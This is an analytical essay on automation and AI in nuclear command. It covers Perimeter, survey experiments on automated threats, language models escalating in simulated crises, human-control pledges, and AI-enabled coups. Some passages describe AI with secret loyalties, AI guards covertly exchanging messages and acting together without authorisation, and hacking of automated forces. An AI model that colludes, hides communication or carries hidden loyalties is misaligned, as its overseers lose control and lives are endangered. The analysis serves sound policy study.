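*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) surveys the main objections to automation. One is that the equipment might fail. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it an error and did not pass the warning on. Engineers could not test an automated replacement for such an officer against real data, because two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war. Another objection is that an adversary might hack the system, either to start a war or to prevent retaliation.

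Keeping a person in charge does not remove all these problems. People can trust a computer too much, and an officer who has seen a system work for years may be less willing than Petrov to overrule it. Computers can also act too fast for anyone to correct them. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. The market recovered, but a government could not recall missiles it had launched. Schwartz and Horowitz find that nearly all scholars, including those relatively optimistic about automation, see a substantial risk in removing people from decisions about nuclear use.

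### North Korea's automatic strike

Under a North Korean law of September 2022, if an enemy attack endangers the command and control of the country's nuclear forces, a nuclear strike should follow "automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. The law is probably meant to discourage South Korea and the United States from trying to kill Kim Jong Un at the start of a war.

This condition is much easier to meet than the ones reported for Perimeter. A conventional missile aimed at Kim's command post could be enough, while Perimeter's sensors checked for nuclear explosions. The law also refers to danger to the command system, which might exist before Kim is dead or out of contact. A person or an automated system would have to judge whether the danger was great enough.

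The law doesn't say that a machine would launch the weapons. "Automatically" could simply mean that officers have standing orders to fire if they lose contact with Kim, which would be a form of predelegation. The officers would then keep a practical veto, which might be stronger than usual because Kim, who could punish them for refusing, might be dead. There is no public evidence that North Korea has built equipment that launches missiles without them. The published threat may deter an attack either way, since an enemy cannot safely assume that the officers would refuse.

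### Automated threats and the British experiment

Perimeter and North Korea's law are both meant for retaliation. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) considers a more aggressive use, in which a state invades a neighbour and threatens an automatic nuclear strike on anyone who intervenes.

Such threats are normally hard to believe. A target that can retaliate with its own nuclear weapons may think the threat is a bluff, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window can win, because the other driver knows that he can no longer swerve. In theory, a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does something similar by removing the people who could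 have stopped the launch.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this theory with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that in 2030, with Vladimir Putin still in power, Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO ally that Britain is bound to defend. In the scenario, Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia.

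In one version Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other Russian artificial intelligence would launch a weapon automatically if the early warning system detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Participants in both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, and those in the automated group also read that the system was on. They then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said how strongly they would support crossing it.

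| | First public survey | Second public survey | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Stated that a computer "rather than Putin" would decide | Yes | No | No |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | Up by 12.3 percentage points | Significantly higher | No significant difference; about 39% in both versions |
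| Effect on support for crossing Putin's line | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | Down by about 9 percentage points |
| Effect on the perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up by more than 13 percentage points | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20% of the people who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. Automation did not make people significantly more likely to see Russia as a threat, favour more military spending or oppose nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected all three effects, which would have been disadvantages for the state making the threat. They suggest that an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, had already pushed those attitudes close to their limits.

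The results support the theory only in part. The public found automated threats more believable, but in the second survey they were not significantly less willing to intervene. The MPs were less willing to intervene even though they did not find the automated threat more believable. In their later article, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automated threats "were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down", which oversimplifies their data.

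They offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, because nobody can bargain with it, and may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to something as unusual as an automated nuclear threat. The experiment tested neither explanation, and the size of the effect is uncertain because only 117 MPs took part.

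Even in the first survey, where automation had its clearest effects, 42% to 47% of participants supported crossing Putin's line, depending on the version. Russia would therefore have taken an enormous risk for a modest change in British opinion. Survey participants also know that no city will be destroyed if they answer wrongly, so their answers may be a poor guide to what a cabinet would do.

The experiment also gave the threatening state an advantage that it would struggle to get in reality. Putin would have to convince foreign governments that the automatic system existed, that it was on and that nobody would cancel the strike. He could stage a test or announce the system publicly, but he could not easily prove that he had no hidden way to switch it off. He would also have good reasons to keep one, since without it a fault in the warning system could start a nuclear war that he did not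 want. Giving up more of his ability to stop the launch would make his threat more believable but leave him with less control over whether his country survived.

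## Where AI enters nuclear command, and what governments have promised

The British survey participants imagined a computer that could launch a nuclear weapon without human approval. There is no public evidence that any nuclear-armed state has given modern artificial intelligence (AI) that power. Most of the documented work concerns the stages before a launch order, when people work out whether an attack is under way and what to tell the leader. Software at those stages can change what the leader decides, even if the leader still gives the order.

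### What the United States uses, builds and plans

American early-warning systems detect and track missiles semi-automatically, and human operators judge what the tracks mean. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes two efforts to add AI. In 2024 the weapons maker Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. In September 2026 the press reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, planned software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and highlight connections that analysts might miss. The first was still in development and the second was only planned, so neither shows that AI now helps decide whether a nuclear warning is real.

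The clearest claim that AI is already in use comes from the commander of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams". Daryl Kimball quoted him in the Arms Control Association speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The commander named no system in the quoted remark, and the data could concern anything from missile launches to spare parts.

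The US military also used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets in its 2026 war with Iran. Agahi warns against relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence, citing the 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab that killed more than 150 people. These operations were conventional, but they show that American commanders are willing to use AI for targeting in wartime.

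AI's use in nuclear planning is harder to document. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have written about AI and nuclear stability, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was focusing on general planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees opportunities for AI in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would allow "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025) reports that he also wanted to keep "a human decision in the loop". Lin and Cotton were describing what AI could do, so their statements don't establish that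 it now helps write nuclear war plans.

No public account describes software that recommends nuclear options to the president. AI output could still reach him indirectly if a staff officer used a chatbot to summarise reports or draft a briefing. Scharre and Depp mention work on using AI to protect the networks that transmit nuclear orders against cyberattack, which would not give AI any part in writing or approving an order. Nothing public suggests that AI helps to carry out a launch.

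### Russia and China

Much less is public about the other two large nuclear powers. Published descriptions of Russia's Perimeter system cover sensors and relays from the 1980s. Russian officials have described principles for AI without naming systems. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, quotes a December 2024 Russian submission to the United Nations that calls human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint". In the same submission, Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them clearly.

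China has also published only principles. Its apparent move towards quick retaliation would give it a reason to automate the analysis of warnings, but that is weak evidence that it has. The American record is fuller partly because American commanders talk in public and journalists report on military contracts, so it doesn't show that the United States is ahead.

### Approving without really deciding

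A president who receives a warning of an attack hears a summary and chooses from options that other people have prepared. If software ranks the reports and the options, it can determine much of the decision before the briefing starts. Suppose it rates an attack as 95% likely and offers three retaliatory strikes, but omits that ground radars have detected nothing. The president could still refuse all three, but he would not know that the radar data gave him a good reason to.

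People also leave things out of briefings, but a president can question them, and different advisers may know different things. If one program writes the summary for everybody in the conference, they will all share its errors, and their agreement will be weak evidence that the warning is right.

Merging data can weaken a check in the same way. Suppose the satellites and the radars each wrongly report an attack on one night in 1,000, independently of each other. Both would be wrong on the same night about once in a million nights. Now suppose a program combines their data, and on one night in 10,000 a fault in it makes both appear to show an attack. False reports that appear confirmed would become about 100 times more common. These figures are invented. Good software could also catch errors that tired officers miss, but it would have to be extremely reliable to outweigh the loss of independence.

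AI could give the president more time to decide. In Blair's timeline for a Russian attack, assessment and briefing take up the first ten minutes, and the president then has about seven to decide. If software halved the time for assessment and briefing, he could have twelve. He would get the extra minutes only if the government left them to him rather than using them to act sooner. Cotton valued AI partly for its "decision advantage", which usually means acting faster than an opponent. Kimball warns that the extra speed may endanger human oversight of the decisions and the plans behind them.

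People also defer to machines they are supposed to supervise. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained their crews to trust the software.

An excellent record can lead officers to trust warning software more than they should. Suppose the software correctly dismisses 99.9% of harmless events, such as fires and satellite launches, and never misses an attack. If it examines 10,000 harmless events over a period with a 1% chance of one real attack, it will raise about ten false alarms, and any given alarm will have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. Yet its operators would know it as a system that is right 99.9% of the time. An officer who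 rejects nine out of ten false alarms would forward one. If years of reliable performance have led him to reject only two, he would forward eight, though the procedure would still list him as the person who decides.

### What Stanislav Petrov could stop

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a centre south of Moscow reported that satellites had seen an American missile take off, and then four more. The computers rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel at the centre, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

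He later explained that a real surprise attack would have involved far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Still, he put the odds of a false alarm at about 50-50. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the heat of missile engines.

Petrov commanded no weapons and could neither order a launch nor block one, but his report could influence the people who did decide. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, the warning would have gone to the General Staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, who might still have waited for radar confirmation. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have considered using nuclear weapons based on one warning system. Russia had an interest in saying so, and a confident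 report from Petrov would have arrived at a tense time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. He probably made nuclear war less likely that night, but nobody can say by how much.

If Andropov had wanted to start a war without any warning of attack, Petrov could not have stopped it. His doubt was a check on a machine and protected the Soviet leadership from acting on bad information.

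Petrov was an engineer by training, and he believed that another officer on the same shift would have raised the alarm. He could also compare the satellite warning with the radars, which had detected nothing. Software that merged both sources might have made that comparison and suppressed the alarm, as the builders of such systems hope. It might also have hidden the disagreement between the sources from Petrov, who thought it mattered.

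### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are a likely way for AI to enter briefings and options. Two studies from 2026 tested how these models respond to nuclear crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew this had happened.

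In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or preparations. The table gives the percentage of each model's appearances in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of a strategic strike or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne's scale ranks threatening a strategic strike above using tactical nuclear weapons, so the first column seems to include cases in which a model only made the threat. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because the accident rule escalated actions that were already extreme. A few of the paper's notes describe GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war, but according to the main text, only Gemini did so deliberately, and only once.

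In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached at least the tactical level 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75% of its matches. This matters because a warning of incoming missiles also imposes a deadline. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario's story.

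In Payne's games, no model used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Software with this tendency might leave concessions out of a list of options it drafted for a leader. This is an extrapolation, because the models were playing leaders trying to win and were not advising anyone.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) directly asked eight models from American and Chinese developers for advice in 151 scenarios, 76 of which concerned escalation. The researchers varied the country and some of the wording. In the escalation scenarios, a model recommended one of five actions: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. The researchers asked every version of each question five times and collected about 380,000 responses.

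Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation responses and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. The combined rate for threats and use was 31% when the models were advising North Korea and 10% when they were advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy. The rate rose significantly for three models, by about 4 to 8 percentage points, when added sentences described the state's survival as in danger and a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response.

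The answers were also unstable. They matched across all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could bring the president conflicting advice, and an officer who asked only once would not know that the answer could change.

The two studies differ considerably on how readily models use nuclear weapons, and their formats probably explain much of the difference. Payne's models competed over many turns, with reputations to protect and territory to lose, while Jensen and colleagues asked isolated multiple-choice questions. Most of the models also differed between the studies. Neither format resembles a real conference, and the multiple-choice answers didn't include asking for more information, which is what Kehler said he would do.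 In a small follow-up where models could reject the listed answers, they did so in 12 of 64 escalation responses.

Neither study compared the models with people facing the same questions, so the results can't show whether AI advice would be worse than a general's. An earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. The unstable answers are a stronger reason for caution, because an adviser whose recommendation changes when someone repeats the question is a poor guide, whatever humans would have said.

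### What the pledges cover

Governments usually describe their policy as keeping a human "in the loop". Under a 2012 US Department of Defense definition, this means that a weapon needs a human operator to select and authorise its targets. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but it can act without their approval. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what governments mean by these terms or by "human control".

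The broadest pledge, and one of the oldest, dates from August 2022, when the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. This covers the leader, those who assess a warning and those who carry out an order. The three governments made the pledge in a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so it is a political commitment. Two months earlier, Britain had promised to maintain "human political control" of its weapons, a phrase that does not mention crews.

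On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) says this echoes the 2022 paper. The new text is much narrower, however, because it covers only the decision itself, not informing or executing it. Getting China to say this jointly with the United States was still an achievement, but the two leaders didn't describe any procedure for maintaining human control.

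The US Congress included a different version in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. Section 1638 states, as American policy, that the use of AI should leave intact the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use. It therefore covers the execution of those decisions, which the US–China statement left out. It doesn't specify how many people must act or whether they may refuse.

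The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution passed on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but it is not legally binding.

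According to the United Nations, opponents of the resolution included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China, India and Pakistan must therefore have abstained. The United States, Britain and France voted against a text that cites their earlier commitments and restates much of their own policy.

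The American reason for opposing the resolution is not entirely clear. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes a US objection to "creating a global governance regime", but the delegation was explaining its vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general. It may have opposed both for the same reason.

Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes that the next NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus. It therefore produced only separate national statements on AI. The Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions". The Biden administration's 2022 wording had covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing them. The new version could be weaker, since one person somewhere in each process might satisfy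 it, though its drafters may just have wanted a shorter sentence. France referred to its 2022 pledge. Russia said that human judgement played "a decisive role" and mentioned strict oversight by its top military and political leaders.

### A leader alone with the machine

A hypothetical command system with only one person left in it helps show what these texts protect. Software detects an attack, picks the targets, writes the order and fires the missiles, and the leader's only task is to press a button marked "approve".

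| Text | What must stay human | Whose commitment | Would the leader's approval be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, 2022 | Critical actions in informing and executing a decision | United States, Britain, France | No, on a natural reading |
| US–China statement, 2024 | The decision | The two presidents | Yes |
| US defence authorisation act, fiscal 2025 | Actions in carrying out the president's decision | United States | No |
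| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "Ultimate responsibility" and control of weapons | China | Yes |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | Control and oversight of command systems | All states, without legal force | Unclear; perhaps, if he can stop the system |
| Russian NPT report, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgement | Russia | Probably |
| American NPT report, 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | United States | No, on a natural reading |
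| Indian statements, 2026 | The decision | India | Yes |

China's white paper says that human control should "prevent unauthorized actions". An order from Xi would be authorised, so this wording protects him from machines and subordinates but does not restrain him. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India's position at a UN debate in October was that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". The plural "humans" is probably just a manner of speaking, although India's procedure does involve a council.

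The American texts do better on this test because they refer to execution. But a government could comply with them by giving one loyal aide a key to turn after the president approves. None of the texts in the table requires that the people involved be independent of the leader, understand what they are doing or have the power to stop a launch. A crew would still count as human involvement even if the system could bypass its refusal. So would an officer who approves whatever the software recommends, because the pledges require a person to take part but don't specify how much that person must contribute.

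None of the pledges sets up inspections. Congress could question American officials about section 1638 and refuse money for a programme that breached it. Foreign governments have no such access. To check a rival's software, they would have to examine some of its most secret networks, then make sure nobody changed the code afterwards. Lin recognises this problem and recommends that states also limit their own use of AI. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on implementing or enforcing the principle. The UN resolution asks nuclear-armed states only for voluntary reports on their measures, "without prejudice to national security".

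## Whether automation would remove a check on a ruler bent on staying in power

A ruler could keep several of these pledges and still remove every officer who might one day desert him, as long as he launched the weapons himself. The closest published argument for why that might matter is about ordinary armed forces. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy.

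Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have often refused to help with coups, so a plotter has to work out beforehand who would join him. If robots and drones replaced the soldiers and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need soldiers' consent. The armed forces might deploy machines that put a leader's orders above the law, developers might build in a hidden loyalty, or an attacker might hack machines already in service. Someone with much better AI than everyone else might also build a new force in secret.

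These claims are about machines that are far more capable than today's and could replace soldiers completely, though they would not have to replace the whole army. Forethought points out that 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, both succeeding because other troops did not intervene. A head of state might not need to command loyal units if he or she could keep them from acting.

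The paper mentions nuclear weapons only in footnotes and does not discuss who commands them. Its argument about soldiers does not necessarily apply to missile crews. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd denies a coup something it needs immediately, but hardly any coup would need to launch a missile.

### The argument in five premises

Applied to nuclear weapons, the argument runs as follows:

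1. Control of nuclear weapons would help a ruler or faction keep power.
2. That control depends on people, such as guards, code-keepers and launch crews.
3. Those people could withhold it.
4. Automation would make them unnecessary.
5. Nothing else would do what they did.

If all five claims are true, automating nuclear command would remove a check on a ruler bent on staying in power. If only the first is false, automation would still take away the officers' power to withhold the weapons, but that would have little effect on who governs.

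### What the weapons can do for a ruler at home

Nuclear weapons are of little use to a ruler against his own people. He can't use one on a crowd in his capital without killing his supporters and officials, and the crowd knows it. The Soviet Union had the world's largest arsenal in August 1991 and broke up four months later.

Foreign armies are also a small part of the threat to rulers. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two-thirds of them and foreign intervention about one in twenty, so even a perfect deterrent against invasion would not have helped most of the others.

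But foreign help can also decide a civil war. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who had given up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003. If he had had working nuclear weapons, NATO would probably have been more cautious. It could still have imposed sanctions or sent the rebels arms, since a threat to use nuclear weapons against a government for sending rifles is hard to believe.

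Foreign recognition may matter more. If a country splits, foreign governments will want to know who has the warheads, and they will talk to that person whether or not they like him. He can then present those talks at home as evidence that he has won. The first premise therefore holds in a limited form. Nuclear weapons can help a ruler whose position is disputed while foreign governments decide whom to deal with, but they do not replace a loyal police force.

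### How much of a check there is to remove

People now run nuclear forces, but it is much less clear whether they could withhold the weapons from a ruler. In the United States, no one has a legal veto over the president, and the Minuteman voting system lets a squadron launch even if many of its launch officers refuse. No officer in any country is known to have refused a ruler's order to launch. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* attributes the military's influence to the concessions that presidents might make to its expertise. Officers who shape a president's options have real power over a nuclear war, but that power does not stop him from staying in office.

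The check is stronger when two people claim to be the ruler. Suppose an American president loses an election, says the result was fraudulent and refuses to leave. At noon on 20 January, he and his successor both telephone the war room. The officers there do not need a right to refuse the president, because they only have to decide which caller is the president. They can refuse the other caller and honestly say that they are following the law. Their training would then lead them to obey the claimant they had chosen.

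Custodians can also affect the outcome by doing nothing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes this point about security forces in general, which can overthrow a government or allow others to. A depot commander who keeps the gates shut denies the warheads to both sides.

The historical record offers only modest support for this. Officers are a check only if they are not already on the usurper's side. In August 1991 the officers around Gorbachev's terminal followed their military superiors while the KGB cut off the president. In October 1999, 17 months after Pakistan's first nuclear tests, the army overthrew the elected prime minister. It already dominated the nuclear programme, so he had no independent custodians to turn to.

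Even unreliable officers may restrain a ruler who cannot predict what they will do. If he needs five commanders and thinks each is 80% likely to support him, the chance that all five will is only about 33%. He can't ask them outright, because one might report him. If machines replaced them, his engineers could test the code-keeping software in a thousand simulated succession disputes before a real one. Forethought notes that a coup would be much less risky for someone who could reliably assess which AI systems would support it.

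### Why a ruler who fears a coup might want automation

To protect themselves from their own armed forces, rulers promote relatives and loyalists, set up rival guards and keep units from talking to one another. Political scientists call this coup-proofing. Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist at MIT, has studied why it hurts armies. An officer promoted for loyalty may be a poor commander, and units that aren't allowed to talk to each other fight badly together.

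A ruler who keeps the warheads and codes away from his generals makes retaliation less certain, because an enemy who kills him may escape any response. Arceneaux argues that weaknesses in command can undermine a state's ability to strike back, which many strategists had treated as easy to obtain. A ruler who instead gives his generals usable weapons gives them something to bargain with if they turn on him.

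Narang (2019) argues in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* that every state at some point hands over the ability to use its nuclear weapons, whoever has the formal authority. Some states do this in peacetime, and others do it early, midway or late in a conflict. A ruler who fears his generals more than his foreign enemies will want to do it as late as possible.

Automation might let a ruler avoid depending on his officers altogether. A machine could hold the codes and respond to an attack after his death, so no general would have a weapon he could use. That would matter more to a dictator who distrusts his officers than to an elected president who already relies on his. North Korea's law on automatic strikes is similarly meant to make killing Kim Jong Un useless. But if the law works through officers with standing orders, Kim still depends on them.

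There is little direct evidence about such rulers. Arceneaux (2021) observes in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* that detailed analysis of nuclear command has been scarce since the Cold War. His dissertation, *Beyond the Rubicon*, draws on archives and on interviews with political and military elites from India, Pakistan and apartheid South Africa. None of the three had a leader with Kim's personal control, so any claim about what such a dictator would do with automation is inferred from his incentives.

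A ruler who wanted automation to help him stay in power would not have to admit it. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) bases its case for automation entirely on foreign threats. A ruler worried about his generals could give the same reason, and it might be partly true.

The transition from human nuclear custodians to machines would be dangerous for the ruler. Erica De Bruin, who studies how rulers prevent coups, found that rival security forces make a coup attempt less likely to succeed, but that creating a new force makes an attempt more likely in the following year. Replacing the custodians would probably take more than a year, and officers who saw it coming would have a reason to act against the ruler while they still held the weapons.

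### Machines that a ruler might not trust

A ruler might also decide that he trusts the machines less than the generals. Suppose he has a hundred AI agents guard his codes and orders them to work separately. If they found a way to exchange messages, they could begin to act together in ways he never authorised, perhaps before anyone noticed.

Two-person rules rely on colleagues not conspiring, and AI agents might conspire more easily than human guards. Forethought warns that an entire AI workforce could be copies of a single system with a secret loyalty. Copies of one model may also share the same faults, so adding copies would be a poor substitute for a second officer with his own judgement.

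Hacking is another danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of it, while most other attacks would only disable it. An intruder in a central code system might gain control of every weapon in the country, whereas a depot commander who changes sides takes only one depot with him. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Forethought's paper *AI-enabled coups* says that someone who stages a coup with AI has to trust the AI, because he cannot easily use people to control it.

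These objections apply mainly to general-purpose AI. A ruler could use much simpler equipment to hold his codes, like the coded panel that the US Air Force gave its missile crews in 1977. Such a panel can break or be breached, but it does not invent new tactics. A frightened ruler would also compare the machine with the officers he has. If he thinks they have a one in five chance of overthrowing him this year, he may accept a machine he considers only fairly safe.

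The ruler would still need some people. The tritium in modern warheads decays by half about every 12 years, so technicians have to replace it. Their refusal would weaken the arsenal over years but would hardly matter in the week of a coup. The administrators of the code system, however, could intervene within minutes. The fourth premise is therefore too strong. But automation would leave the ruler dependent on far fewer people, whom he could choose, pay and watch more closely than thousands of guards and crew members.

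### What might take the officers' place

A machine that followed the law might be a better check than the officers it replaced, because it would have no career or family for a ruler to threaten. Forethought expects considerable pressure for military AI to obey the law as well as its commanders. If the government built the code system to follow the law, a president's codes would stop working when his term expired.

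Whether an automated system would check a ruler bent on staying in power depends on its having the right facts. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities disagree about who holds office, and each side can produce documents to support its claim. Forethought warns that AI systems will by default know less about their surroundings than people do and be easier to fool. A leader could also use his own AI to search for a legal argument that the custodial system would accept, even a loophole that no officer would take seriously.

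In August 1991, the coup plotters announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern, but the relief crew for his nuclear terminal knew from his travel plans that this was untrue. Software given only the decree and a doctor's letter would have had no information contradicting them. Even so, the crew's knowledge was not a check on the plotters, because the officers still obeyed orders.

Other checks would survive if the government automated only its nuclear forces. Courts could rule against the president, civil servants could go on strike and infantry could refuse to clear the streets. But none of them could keep the warheads from him or stop him from using his possession of them to gain recognition abroad. If he also automated the army and police, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, many of those refusals would lose their force too.

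### August 1991 with three different locks

If the Soviet Union had automated the custody of its warheads and the management of their codes by 1991, machines would have guarded the stores, checked who was giving an order and released the weapons without an officer's approval. The KGB cut Gorbachev's communications on the afternoon of 18 August, and the next morning Vice-President Yanaev claimed to be acting president, though parliament had not confirmed him. If those events had still happened under the automated system, control of the weapons on 19 August would have depended on what the designers had tied the codes to.

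Suppose that during the August 1991 coup, the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons had been automated to obey whoever held the office of president. Somebody would have had to maintain a record of who that was. If a government decree had been enough to change the record, Yanaev would have controlled the weapons by morning. If only a vote of parliament could have changed it, he would not have controlled them, and Gorbachev would have remained the registered president but had no line on which to give an order. The real officers hesitated partly because Yanaev looked weak, and the record would not have included that.

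Codes tied to Gorbachev personally, perhaps through his fingerprints and a password, would have protected him best. By isolating him, the plotters would have locked themselves out. They were holding him and his family in the compound and could have tried to force him, but he had already refused to endorse their state of emergency. While he was isolated, the country could not have retaliated against an attack. Soviet planners would have hated that weakness and might well have added a fallback that passed control to the General Staff after some hours of silence, in which case the plotters would only have had to wait.

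If the codes had been in the General Staff's machines, whoever could instruct those machines would have controlled the arsenal. Defence Minister Yazov, one of the plotters, would have had control on 19 August if his credentials alone were enough, or if Moiseev, the chief of the General Staff, had helped him. If the machines had required both men's credentials and Moiseev had been loyal to Gorbachev, nobody would have had control.

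This third design resembles the real system as several witnesses described it, but it leaves out the people below the two men. Under it, the heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force could not have agreed among themselves to block an order, and General Maksimov could not have brought his mobile missiles back to base if they took instructions only from the centre.

The same three designs give different results on 25 December, when Gorbachev resigned and his terminal went to Yeltsin.

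| Codes tied to | In control on 19 August | In control after Gorbachev resigned |
|---|---|---|
| The presidency | Yanaev, if a decree was enough; nobody, if parliament had to vote | Unclear, because Yeltsin was president of Russia and the Soviet office was disappearing |
| Gorbachev himself | Nobody, unless the plotters forced him | Gorbachev, until he agreed to register Yeltsin |
| The General Staff's machines | Yazov, if he had Moiseev's help or did not need it | The General Staff, which could choose whom to accept |

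The personal lock is the safest arrangement against the plotters of August 1991, but the most dangerous that December, when Gorbachev left office. Gorbachev gave up his terminal peacefully. With such a lock, a president who wanted to stay could have kept the arsenal after losing every legal claim to it, and no officer could have handed it to his successor.

The coup would probably have failed under all three designs, because having the nuclear codes would not have changed Yazov's reasons for withdrawing his troops from Moscow. But under the third design, he could have kept control of the arsenal after the troops went home and tried to trade it for immunity from prosecution.

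### Launch, guarding and codes

Most public debate about automation concerns the launch. That is the least useful part to automate for a ruler who wants to stay in power, because he has little reason to fire. An automatic retaliation system might deter foreign governments from attacking him while his officers waver. But a system like Perimeter would retaliate no matter who had switched it on, so it would not by itself help one claimant to the presidency against another.

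Automated guarding would help such a ruler more. It would keep the warheads out of his rivals' hands and remove the human guards who might open the gates or stand aside. But guarding is hard to automate because a guard has to judge who is approaching and why. In 1961 the colonel at the French test site in Algeria kept suspect tank troops waiting in the desert on a pretext. A machine would have had to recognise that French soldiers with genuine orders to be there might be a threat. A machine that followed fixed rules might let such troops in, or might fire on a lawful relief force.

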